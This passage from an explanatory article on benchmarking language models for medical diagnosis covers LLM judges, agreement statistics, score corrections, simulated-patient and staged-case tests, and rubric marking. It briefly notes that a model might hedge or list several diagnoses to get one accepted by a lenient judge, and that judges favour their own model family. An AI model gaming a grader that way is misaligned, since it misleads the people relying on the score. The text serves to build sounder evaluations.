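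The choice of judge also affected the results. Gemini came first when GPT-4.1 was the judge, but GPT-4.1 came first in separate experiments judged by the more lenient GPT-4 Turbo. Sarvari and Al-fagih also gave one model a list of normal laboratory ranges, which raised its hit rate by 0.8 points on average. They found no significant improvement until they gave the judge the same list, since a judge that lacks the normal range for sodium, for example, can't reliably credit a correct diagnosis of low sodium.

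### Clinicians and the Bond score

Clinicians can recognise synonyms and notice details that don't fit the case, but they disagree about answers that are nearly correct. The Bond score, which McDuff's raters used, measures how close an answer came to the correct diagnosis.

If the woman's list includes pulmonary embolism anywhere, it scores 5. A list with "venous thromboembolism" as its best entry would probably score 4, for something very close. One with only "deep vein thrombosis" could get 4 because the same disease process causes both clots, or 3 because it misses the dangerous one. The score doesn't depend on the order of the list or its other entries, so a list of forty diagnoses that ends with pulmonary embolism also gets 5.

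Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, had two internists use the scale to score lists that OpenAI's o1-preview wrote for 143 journal cases. When they compared o1-preview with GPT-4 on 70 of the cases, they counted scores of 4 and 5 as correct. This makes the distinction between 3 and 4 the most important, and raters probably differ most there. They gave 0 to a list with nothing close to the diagnosis, while McDuff's raters gave 1 to a list with nothing related, so average scores from the two studies are not comparable.

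Raters should not know who wrote an answer. In another part of the study, two doctors rated lists of diagnoses for emergency patients, written by either other doctors or models. When asked to guess the source, they said they couldn't tell for 84% and 85% of the lists, so a general liking or dislike of AI probably had little effect on the ratings.

When raters disagree, some teams have them discuss the case and others bring in a third clinician. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also let the more senior or confident rater win. Either way, the team should publish how often the raters agreed before anyone settled the disputes.

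### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers to which two graders gave the same mark. It can be misleading because graders who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of answers on which the graders agreed. Pₑ is the share on which we would expect them to agree if each accepted answers at random, at their usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table gives invented results for graders A and B.

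| Answers marked | Both accept | Only A accepts | Only B accepts | Both reject | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, half of them correct | 43 | 7 | 7 | 43 | 86% | 0.72 |
| 100, nearly all correct | 82 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 86% | 0.28 |
| 160 easy | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 40 hard | 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 55% | 0.10 |
| The easy and hard answers together | 91 | 9 | 9 | 91 | 91% | 0.82 |

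In the second row, each grader accepts 89% of the answers. They would both accept 0.89 × 0.89 of them by chance and both reject 0.11 × 0.11, so Pₑ = 0.8042. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.8042)/(1 − 0.8042) = 0.28.

Brodeur's raters produced almost exactly this contrast. They agreed on 84% of the lists of diagnoses, with a kappa of 0.66, and on 86% of the model's plans for further tests, with a kappa of only 0.28. Nearly all the test plans got the top mark, so the raters had few chances to show that they could recognise a bad one. The 86% agreement is therefore weak evidence that they marked well, though the low kappa doesn't prove that they marked carelessly.

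The last three rows of the table show how a high overall kappa can hide poor agreement on hard answers. The graders agree on every easy answer, such as "PE" or "broken ankle", but do barely better than chance on hard ones, such as "venous thromboembolism". Kappa for the whole set is still 0.82, which most readers would consider excellent. A tester should therefore report agreement on hard answers separately.

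Philipp and colleagues deliberately chose difficult material. They had five language models answer questions from flashcards that German medical students use, then selected 3,800 questions for marking. For 80% of those questions, none of the five answers matched the key word for word. Ten physicians marked the answers. Although they could see the key, the average kappa between pairs of physicians on whether an answer was correct was only 0.61.

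Part of that disagreement may be avoidable, since the physicians worked from written guidelines but did not practice or discuss the grading together. Even so, if two physicians have a kappa of 0.61 with each other, a judge cannot agree almost perfectly with both.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge costs far less than clinicians. Nananukul and Kejriwal paid about $105 for more than 60,000 verdicts. The most important choice is whether to show the judge the correct answer, because without it the judge has to solve the case before it can grade a diagnosis. In what Chandak and colleagues call answer matching, the judge sees the correct answer and only has to decide whether the diagnosis means the same thing.

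One study tested language models as graders, with and without the correct answer, on mathematics problems where a program could establish the truth. It measured agreement with Scott's π, which is similar to kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two graders' average acceptance rate. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.72 without the correct answer and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when given the answer. Multiple-choice results on the same problems scored only 0.26, mostly because models picked correct options for problems they could not solve without them.

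On general-knowledge and science questions, the better models that matched responses against the correct answer agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Strong models that judged responses without seeing the correct answer did worse, and more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

These results probably overstate how well a judge would grade diagnoses. Chandak's team kept only questions that both human graders considered specific enough and believed to have a single correct answer, which left 493 of 800 in one set and 126 of 198 in the other. The graders were two of the researchers, and they also graded by comparing answers with the key. Recognising that two expressions are the same number is also much easier than deciding whether an infarction counts as an embolism.

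In the German study, the best of nine judges, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' consensus. The physicians had a kappa of 0.71 when each was compared with the consensus of the others. On short factual questions, a good judge can therefore agree with the consensus almost as well as a typical physician. But two graders with the same kappa can make different errors, and a judge may repeat the same error thousands of times.

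LLM judges also have biases that affect some models more than others. Nananukul and Kejriwal note that length, position and presentation can affect a verdict. A long explanation could make a wrong diagnosis look well considered, so it is safer to give the judge only the final diagnosis. Chandak's team did this by having models put the diagnosis between markers. A tester can check for bias toward long explanations by adding a paragraph of true but irrelevant medical information to some wrong answers and seeing whether any verdicts change.

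A judge may also favour its own answers or those of related models. Philipp and colleagues compared how different judges marked the same answers. Of the five models that served as both test-taker and judge, four marked their own answers more leniently than judges from other model families did. Judges were also more lenient in five of six comparisons between related models. A judge that is lenient with every model would produce a similar pattern, so favouritism is better measured by how much more leniently a judge marks its own and related models' answers than those of other models.

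Chandak and colleagues saw no sign of such favouritism, possibly because short answers and a strict rule left less room for it. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a developer whose models are not in the test. Nananukul and Kejriwal did this, using Claude Sonnet 5 to judge fourteen models, none of them from Anthropic.

Physicians in the German study could decline to mark an answer outside their expertise, and they did so more often on questions they found difficult. Seven of the nine model judges declined at most 0.51% of the time, and two of the strongest never did. A tester therefore can't rely on a judge to pick out the answers that need a human. A better way is to run two judges from different developers and send their disagreements to a clinician, although this misses any error both make.

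None of these studies tested the judge against answers designed to exploit it. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might give a vague answer, or several answers at once, to get one accepted. Their instructions allowed extra answers as long as those were also correct. For diagnosis, the rule should be either to count only the first condition or to fail any answer that gives more than one.

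### Checking the judge before using it

A random sample of answers is a poor test of a judge because so many answers are easy to grade. A better test divides the answers into groups and takes more from the difficult ones, such as answers that share some words with the answer key and answers on which two judges disagree. Each group should include acceptances, rejections and answers from every model.

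At least two clinicians then mark the sample separately, without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the model. They should see the vignette as well as the answer key, because they can't tell from the key alone that "septic" doesn't fit. A third clinician settles any disagreements.

A sample with a larger share of hard answers than the whole test makes the judge look less accurate than it is, so the tester has to weight the easy and hard groups by their shares of the whole test. Suppose a judge is right on 99% of easy answers and 75% of hard ones, and hard answers make up a fifth of the whole test. If half the sample is hard, the judge will be right on 87% of the sample. Its accuracy on the whole test is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.75, or about 94%.

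The sample also has to be large enough. If clinicians find no errors in n verdicts, the true error rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

before a clean result became less than 5% likely. That limit is 11% for 25 verdicts, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300.

If the check shows the rule needs changing, the tester has to revise it and check it again on new answers. Once the judge passes, the tester freezes the rule, the prompt, the exact model version and the settings, and has that judge mark every answer from every model. The tester should also keep the answers and verdicts, because the judge's developer may later withdraw it.

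### The fifty verdicts behind the 50.9%

Nananukul and Kejriwal did several of these things well. They used one fixed grading rule for all the models, set the judge's temperature to 0, and published the answers and verdicts. They also gave the judge the text of the correct option but not its letter, so it could not grade answers by the option's position.

To check the judge, they hired a licensed veterinarian to review 50 of its verdicts on free-text answers. They drew 25 acceptances and 25 rejections at random, with no more than five from any one model. The veterinarian agreed with all 25 rejections and 24 of the acceptances, and rated the other acceptance borderline. The answer key for that question was breaks in double-stranded DNA, and the model had answered DNA damage in general. This is another case of an answer naming a broader category than the key, and a rule requiring at least as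 much information as the key would have rejected it.

The average score without options was 50.9%. If 96% of the accepted answers were really correct and every rejection was right, the true score would be

0.509 × 0.96 ≈ 48.9%

This treats the borderline answer as wrong, which is the harsher reading.

Even with the 25 endorsed rejections, the true error rate among rejections could still be about 11%. In that case, the judge would have rejected correct answers amounting to another 5.5% of all answers (0.491 × 0.113), and the score would rise from 48.9% to about 54%. The fall from 82.3% with options would then be 28 points instead of 31.

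The acceptances are just as uncertain. One error in 25 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 18%, which would lower the score to 42% if all the rejections were right. Based on this sample, the true score could be anywhere from the low forties to the mid-fifties.

That calculation also assumes that the veterinarian's opinions were independent of the judge's. But the review form showed the judge's verdict and reason, and people tend to accept a plausible explanation they have been shown. A blind review might have found more errors. A veterinarian knows a lot of physiology and pharmacology, but is less likely than a physician to know which human diagnoses doctors treat as interchangeable.

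The random sample was also easier to grade than it needed to be. Across the twelve models in the format comparison, the judge accepted roughly 15,700 answers, and 3,892 of these repeated the correct option word for word. A simple program could therefore probably have marked about six of the 25 acceptances in the review. The judge accepted all 3,892 of the exact matches and rejected all 482 answers that repeated a wrong option. This rules out gross unreliability, but it is little evidence of how well the judge grades near misses.

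The two physicians who checked Fang's judge confirmed only 69% of the answers it accepted. If Nananukul and Kejriwal's judge were equally lenient, their score would fall to 35%. Such leniency seems unlikely, because the veterinarian endorsed 24 of the 25 decisions reviewed, and a judge that lenient would get that result only about once in a thousand reviews. Still, the comparison shows how much a score can depend on the judge, its rule and the people who check it.

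The answer key can be wrong too, and the veterinarian flagged two of the 50 keys. In a separate check, Claude Opus 5.5 examined the keys of 612 questions, most of which the leading models had disagreed on or every model had missed. After a second review, 125 keys still looked wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than another option. Removing those questions raised every model's multiple-choice score by two to three points and changed the order of only two models, which had been tied. No clinician has reviewed the 125 keys, so some may have been flagged by mistake.

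### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

The adjustment to 48.9% uses the share of the judge's acceptances and rejections that were right. A different correction uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, which is the share of wrong answers it rejects.

Let θ be the model's true accuracy, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The judge accepts a share q₁ of the correct answers and 1 − q₀ of the wrong ones, so the score it reports is

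p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges. If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity marks 50.9% of answers correct, the implied true score is (0.509 − 0.05)/0.85 = 54%.

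Confusing the share of a judge's acceptances that were right with its sensitivity can move a corrected score in the wrong direction. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's review, 96% of the judge's acceptances were right. Someone who mistook that figure for the sensitivity, and assumed a specificity of 100%, would divide 50.9% by 0.96 and get 53.0% instead of 48.9%. Nananukul and Kejriwal do report a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 96%, but for judging whether a reconstructed question matched the original. Using those figures would turn 50.9% into 58.6%, which is meaningless because the judge was doing a different task.

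The two corrections also differ in that the tester can reuse only one of them. The table shows the same hypothetical judge, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, grading a strong model and a weak one.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80.0% | 30.0% |
| Score from the judge | 73.0% | 30.5% |
| Acceptances that are right | 98.6% | 88.5% |
| Rejections that are right | 70.4% | 95.7% |

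The judge is equally good in both columns, but its acceptances are more reliable for the strong model because that model gives fewer wrong answers to accept by mistake. Correcting the strong model's score with the last two rows of the weak model's column would give 65.8% instead of 80%. The sensitivity formula recovers the true accuracy for both models. For the same reason, the veterinarian's 96% can adjust the average score of Nananukul and Kejriwal's models, but not their individual scores, which ranged from 30% to 66%.

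Correction also adds uncertainty, because the tester has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a sample. If m₁ is the number of correct answers in that sample, m₀ the number of wrong ones and n the number of questions in the whole test, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

For the judge with the corrected score of 54%, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, given 2,576 test questions and a sample of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. Most of that error comes from the 200-answer sample, so adding more test questions would hardly reduce it.

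Lee and colleagues' method assumes that the judge is equally accurate whichever model it marks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting scores can make a comparison less accurate when that assumption is false. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw scores from Mistral Large as judge put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with a single shared estimate of the judge's accuracy widened that gap to 33 points.

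The reason is the formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This quantity, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any error in the estimates, and no single value of J was right for both models. A judge that can see the answer key should do much better, but it could still be more accurate on one model's style of answer than another's.

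Fiedler recommends having people mark a separate sample for each model and reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each. In the biology example, the formula's margin of error became too wide to be useful even with separate samples. A method called PPI++ did better, correctly putting Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 5. It starts from the human marks on a model's own answers and adjusts them by how much the judge's score on the full test differs from its score on the marked sample.

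Marking a separate sample of answers from each model takes time. Chandak's graders took about a minute per answer on the general-knowledge questions. At that speed, one clinician would need 40 hours to mark 200 answers from each of Nananukul and Kejriwal's twelve models, and a second clinician would need another 40.

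## Testing history-taking and the quality of the reasoning

Even a perfectly graded free-text test can give a model too much help, because a full vignette removes the need to choose what to ask. A correct diagnosis also doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it was sound. To measure history-taking, testers use simulated patients and staged cases. To measure reasoning, they mark longer answers against a list of criteria, or ask the model how a new finding changes the likelihood of a diagnosis.

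### From vignette to conversation

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, turned 2,000 vignettes into conversations for CRAFT-MD. Of these, 1,800 came from MedQA and 200 were skin cases from Derm-Public and Derm-Private. A second language model played the patient in everyday language, and an LLM judge marked the free-text answers. GPT-4, the best model they tested, is long out of date, so the pattern in its scores matters more than how high they were.

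| What GPT-4 had to work with | With four options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| A conversation with the patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| A summary of that conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| The patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

Removing the options lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 33 points with the vignette and 36 in conversation. Having to interview the patient lowered it less, by 19 points with options and 22 without. GPT-4 scored slightly higher with four options and only the patient's opening description (52.0%) than with the whole vignette and no options. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, but the guessing formula still estimates that GPT-4 knew 36% of the answers, nearly three times its free-text score from the same description.

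Some of the vignettes fitted several diagnoses without answer options, and GPT-4 scored higher when Johri's team excluded those vignettes. But dermatologists scored 86% on the skin cases with options and 87% without. In similar comparisons, medical students scored 14 to 21 points lower without options, so specialists working in their own field may need the options much less than students do.

GPT-4 also tended to stop asking questions too soon. Dermatologists read 45 of its conversations and judged that it had collected a complete relevant history in 71% of them. The patient had revealed enough for them to pick out a single most likely diagnosis in only 53%.

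The simulated patient may have caused some of the errors. When a question went beyond the vignette, the patient model either replied that it had no information or denied having the symptom. A false denial could mislead a model that was asking good questions, and Johri and colleagues accept that this may have lowered the scores.

### Findings that a patient can't report

The woman with the swollen calf can describe her pain, but she probably doesn't know her oxygen saturation. A model that can only talk to her therefore lacks evidence that any emergency doctor would have within minutes.

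Sangwon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, measured how much this matters using 218 text-only diagnosis questions from a neurosurgery question bank. They first tested GPT-4o in patient-only conversations like those in CRAFT-MD, then added another language model that supplied examination findings, scans and laboratory results on request.

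| Format | With options | Without options | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vignette | 89.0% | 78.4% | 10.6 |
| Patient only | 60.9% | 30.3% | 30.6 |
| Patient and clinical data | 67.4% | 61.8% | 5.6 |

Without answer options, GPT-4o lost 48 points when it could talk only to the patient, and access to the clinical data restored 31 of those points. Most of the loss was therefore due to missing evidence rather than poor interviewing, though the new prompt may also have helped by mentioning that the data existed. In the patient-only version, 73% of the cases contained objective findings, but GPT-4o asked for them in only about a third.

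More surprisingly, the last column shows that the options added 31 points to GPT-4o's score when it had little information, but only 6 when it could look up the rest. A list of four brain conditions can make up for a missing scan, because the patient's age and history are often enough to choose between them. A tester who finds that options have a large effect in a conversational test should check whether the model could get the evidence it needed.

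Ten neurosurgery residents also answered questions from the version with clinical data. They scored 70.0% in free text, compared with 28.3% for GPT-4o, but the residents and GPT-4o did about equally well when given answer options. This comparison is weak because each resident saw only eight questions, four of them in free text.

### MedRoundsQA and the resident physicians

Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (September 2026) made a larger comparison in *MedRoundsQA*. They selected 1,387 diagnostic cases from MedQA, MedMCQA and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and two general practitioners removed unsuitable cases. GPT-4o then sorted each vignette into a record with 24 fields, and three resident physicians corrected the records.

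The doctor model received a short note from the patient's chart and had up to 20 turns to question a simulated patient, who answered only from the record. The doctor model then wrote a one-line diagnosis. Because the same models also diagnosed each case from the complete record, the difference between the two scores reflects the effect of the interview.

All fifteen models scored lower in conversation, by 13 to 39 points. Kimi-K2.5, the best of them, fell from 72.0% to 41.9%, and GPT-4o fell from 67.5% to 31.6%. In a separate comparison, removing the multiple-choice options from the original questions lowered scores by 10 to 26 points. Mohamed's team concludes that conversation scores should be compared with open-ended scores rather than multiple-choice ones. This is sensible, since comparing them with multiple-choice scores would mix the loss from conversation with the loss from removing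 the options.

The models' questions were nearly always relevant, but they uncovered only 10% to 37% of the information in the records. Asking more questions did not reliably help. Kimi-K2.5 had the best accuracy even though it uncovered 14%, and most models stopped improving after 6 to 12 turns.

Three resident physicians took the same test on 60 difficult cases. They got 27, 29 and 31 right, an average of 48%, and used about seven turns per case. Five models averaged 27% correct and used about twelve turns per case. The best model got 19 right, eight fewer than the lowest-scoring resident, so the residents' lead is unlikely to be luck.

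It is unclear how far the result applies to current models. The five models tested were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a DeepSeek model and two medical models, all well behind the leading models of late 2026. Even Kimi-K2.5 was not among them. The 60 cases also don't seem to have been especially difficult for the models, which had averaged 29% on the whole set.

Mohamed's team then examined 943 wrong diagnoses from three of the models. In 40% of them, the model hedged or gave general advice about further tests, even after it had gathered enough evidence. In 30%, it never asked the few questions the reviewers considered decisive, such as whether a patient with possible heart failure gets breathless lying flat. In another 13%, it named a broad syndrome when the case supported a specific disease. The doctor model only had to give a "provisional" diagnosis, so some of the hedging might disappear if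 the prompt demanded one named disease. Missed questions are a more serious fault, and no test that provides a full vignette could reveal them.

Accuracy also depended on how patients spoke. With the medical facts unchanged, it was 7 to 8 points lower for patients with the least education than for those with the most. The drop may be larger with real people. Mohamed and colleagues cite a trial by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 participants, in which language models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of scenarios, while participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

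### Microsoft's simulated gatekeeper

A month after MedRoundsQA, *Science* published a Microsoft study comparing a computer system, MAI-DxO, with doctors. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. MAI-DxO scored 83% on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and physicians scored 36%.

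Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) had described the method in a preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They converted 304 of the journal's cases into staged encounters. The test-taker starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. It gets only one attempt at the diagnosis.

A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case, including the answer, and releases only what the test-taker specifically requests. If the test-taker wrote "do some blood tests" for the woman with the swollen calf, the gatekeeper would refuse because the request is too vague. If the test-taker ordered a D-dimer, it would get the value without interpretation. It would see the CT report only after ordering the scan.

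Test-takers often request results that the published case doesn't mention. At first the gatekeeper answered "Not Available", but this revealed which requests didn't lead toward the diagnosis. Nori's team therefore had it invent a realistic result that fitted the rest of the case. Since the gatekeeper knows the diagnosis, an invented result could give it away. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses flagged eight as potentially problematic but judged that none leaked the diagnosis. They would have found it harder to notice if a dozen invented results each pointed slightly toward the diagnosis.

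An LLM judge with access to the case file then scored the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and Nori and colleagues counted 4 and 5 as correct. A score of 4 requires the core disease to be right but allows a missing detail that would hardly change treatment. Adding an unrelated diagnosis to the right one lowers the score to 3, so a model can't pass by naming two diseases. When physicians checked the judge, they disagreed with it 5 times out of 112, and in 4 of those they thought it was too strict.

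MAI-DxO uses one language model to play five doctors. They keep a ranked list of three likely diagnoses, choose tests to tell these apart, argue against the top-ranked diagnosis, control spending and check for mistakes. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese column, retells a case from the *Science* paper about a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own pursued nerve disorders and ended with a vague explanation. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

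One well-chosen case doesn't show that the five roles improve results in general. In the preprint, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% alone and 79.9% inside MAI-DxO, but the estimated cost of visits and tests fell from $7,850 to $2,397 per case. For o3, the arrangement mainly saved money, though a costlier version scored 85.5%. Across models from several companies, MAI-DxO raised scores by an average of 11 percentage points.

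### The conditions for the physicians

The physicians in the *Science* study were generalists. The 36% is the score of those who could use textbooks and search the web. Those without references scored 22%, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The same article cites TechCrunch's objection that hospitals would pass cases this hard to specialists or a team.

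That is a fair objection to calling the system better than doctors, but it doesn't mean that the simulation held the physicians back. Most generalists fail to diagnose these cases correctly however a tester presents them. In McDuff and colleagues' study, doctors with search tools read similar cases in full and still put the correct diagnosis first only 24% of the time.

The gap was smaller on more ordinary patients. *SDBench*, the benchmark's public page by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes a further set of cases from hospital records. On emergency admissions, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. The simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Microsoft has begun work with a Boston hospital to find out.

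### Do models fail without options?

These results show that some language models can diagnose without a list of answers. Without answer options or a complete vignette, MAI-DxO solved most of a set of cases that editors had picked for their difficulty. The o3 model, from early 2025, did nearly as well without the extra roles.

The narrower claim that options raise scores still holds. Nobody has published results for the same staged cases with options, so the 83% can't be used to work out how many points MAI-DxO would have gained from them. The large losses in CRAFT-MD and MedRoundsQA also still hold for the models tested there.

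Better models cannot explain the whole disagreement, because MedRoundsQA and Microsoft's preprint both tested GPT-4o. On the 60 difficult MedRoundsQA cases, it scored 28% and the residents 48%. In the preprint, it scored 49% and the physicians 20%, so the two tests must differ in what they require.

Access to tests is probably the main difference. Microsoft's gatekeeper will supply a scan or a biopsy to anyone who orders it by name, and the right biopsy can settle a case. That rewards wide knowledge of rare diseases, which is a strength of language models. In MedRoundsQA, the doctor model depends mostly on what it can learn by questioning a patient, who may be vague or use the wrong words, whereas the gatekeeper never misremembers and answers in clinical language. Microsoft's figures are the better starting point for a hospital that wants help with puzzling inpatients, while a company building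 a chatbot for the public would learn more from MedRoundsQA.

Neither test measures the breadth of the differential, because each marks only one final diagnosis.

### Marking an answer against a rubric

Testers judge the reasoning itself by asking for a longer answer and marking it against a rubric, a written list of criteria that usually have different weights. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) reports that HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, and that 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to build it.

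For each conversation, physicians write criteria for a good reply and give each one a weight. The model being tested writes the next reply. A grader, which in HealthBench is another language model, then marks each criterion separately as met or not met. The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight available.

Here is an invented rubric for the woman with the swollen calf. The short answer reads, "Probably a pulmonary embolism. Send her for a CT scan of the lung arteries now." The long answer covers her risk factors and several other diagnoses, but recommends a D-dimer test first and a scan only if the result is abnormal.

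| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names pulmonary embolism as the leading diagnosis | 5 | Met | Met |
| Sends her for a CT scan whatever a D-dimer might show | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Cites the swollen calf as evidence of a clot | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Names at least two alternatives | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Mentions the long flight | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Is easy to follow | 1 | Met | Met |
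| **Score** | 19 | 11/19 = 58% | 14/19 = 74% |

The long answer scores higher, although it could leave a dangerous clot untreated. Its lead comes from three criteria that each take about a sentence to meet. A rubric like this rewards length, because every extra remark might meet another criterion and a useless one loses no points.

Changing the weights can reverse the result. If the CT scan were worth 10 points instead of 5, the short answer would score 67% and the long one 58%. Another remedy, used in HealthBench, is to give some criteria negative points. If relying on a D-dimer lost 5 points, the long answer would drop to 47%. A tester can also set a word limit and report the average length of each model's answers, which would at least show whether the highest-scoring model also wrote the longest answers.

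Rubrics do have an advantage over a single mark for the whole answer. A grader could easily be impressed by the long answer's thoroughness and overlook the D-dimer. When the scan has its own line in the rubric, the grader has to look for it.

### Five scenarios and 184 criteria

Ismail's team used this method for a small, deliberately hard comparison. Practising clinicians wrote five scenarios from their own specialties, including a cardiac arrest during brain surgery and a ruptured aorta at a hospital with no vascular surgeon. Each clinician drafted an ideal answer, and the team derived 25 to 62 criteria from it, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). A second clinician reviewed each rubric.

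Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 47%, GPT 5.4 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. These averages are low partly because the team kept a scenario only if the three models' mean score was below 60%. The scores therefore can't be used to judge how the models would do on ordinary cases, and five scenarios are too few to rank the models with much confidence.

Ismail and colleagues mainly conclude that the models showed an inversion of clinical priority, because they met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria and only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. The full results support a more modest conclusion.

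| Weight | Number of criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27% | 34% | 45% |
| 4 | 21 | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| 5 | 108 | 32% | 32% | 42% |

There is no clear trend from weight 3 upwards, and Gemini did best on the critical items. The inversion depends on eleven low-weight criteria. Many of these probably concern layout and following instructions, since the models met nearly all the criteria of those kinds. Models are evidently better at formatting a clinical plan than at getting it right, but the results don't show that they neglect the most important medical points in favour of lesser ones.

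The weights also made little difference to the scores. Critical criteria carry 70% of the total weight, but counting every criterion equally across the whole set would raise each model's score by only about 2 points.

More worryingly, every model missed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria. But 33 of those 55 came from one scenario, about a woman with severe asthma and pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure in pregnancy) who was expecting twins. Across the other four scenarios, every model missed the same 22 of 70.

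That scenario illustrates why it matters who writes the criteria. The central question was whether to give labetalol, a blood-pressure drug that can narrow the airways. The rubric required the models to call it a relative contraindication and to weigh its benefits against the severity of her asthma. All three models ruled the drug out entirely and failed the criterion. Ismail and colleagues support their view with data showing that 18.5% of women with both conditions received the drug intravenously. But more than four in five did not, so at least some obstetricians might have accepted the models' answer.

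A model can lose many marks over one disagreement of this kind. If the criteria come from a single ideal answer, a model that chooses another drug may also fail the criteria about the expected drug's dose, its monitoring and what to do if it doesn't work. A safer procedure is to have several clinicians answer the case separately, keep the criteria that most of them would insist on, and add alternatives where they differ.

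Other failures are harder to defend. In one scenario, a blood marker of heart strain had fallen from 1,240 to 680, and no model used the drop as evidence against the heart failure diagnosis made on admission. In another, all three missed that a painkiller, a diuretic and a blood-pressure drug had together damaged the patient's kidneys, which then cleared an aspirin-like poison too slowly. Listing "salicylate poisoning" as an answer option would probably have hidden this failure.

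The marking seems reasonably consistent, since three LLM graders agreed with the clinicians on 93% to 95% of the criteria. Those figures are somewhat inflated, because clinicians rechecked any mark that at least two graders disagreed with.

### Script concordance tests

A script concordance test has fixed options but asks the test-taker to reassess a hypothesis instead of choosing a diagnosis. The test-taker reads a short case and a hypothesis, then learns one new fact and rates how it changes the hypothesis's likelihood, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). For the woman with the swollen calf, the hypothesis might be pulmonary embolism and the new fact a normal D-dimer.

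There is no single correct answer. A panel of experienced clinicians takes the test first, and the most popular rating earns full marks. Under the usual scoring rule, any other rating earns the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular one. Suppose 20 clinicians answered the D-dimer question like this:

| Rating | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
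| Panel members | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Marks | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who picked a rating at random would average 0.4 on this question, compared with 0.25 on a four-option MedQA question, so scores from the two kinds of test are not comparable.

The question already names the diagnosis, so a model can't use the options to find it by elimination. But this also means the test can't show whether the model would have thought of an embolism on its own. It measures how the model handles evidence about a hypothesis it has been given.

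McCoy and colleagues published a large set of these questions for language models in 2025. The public version has 750 questions from ten international collections, in fields from surgery to psychiatry, according to Warner and colleagues. *ER-Reason* (2025), which applies the same idea to emergency medicine, summarizes the first results as showing that models consistently did worse than expert clinicians.

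Models trained to reason at length usually do better than ordinary ones, but here they did worse. Prompting has a similar effect. When researchers told GPT-4.1 to use step-by-step clinical reasoning, its MedQA score rose from 86.4% to 93.0%, but its script concordance score fell from 77.7% to 74.7%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The model overestimated the effect of new information and chose extreme ratings more often.

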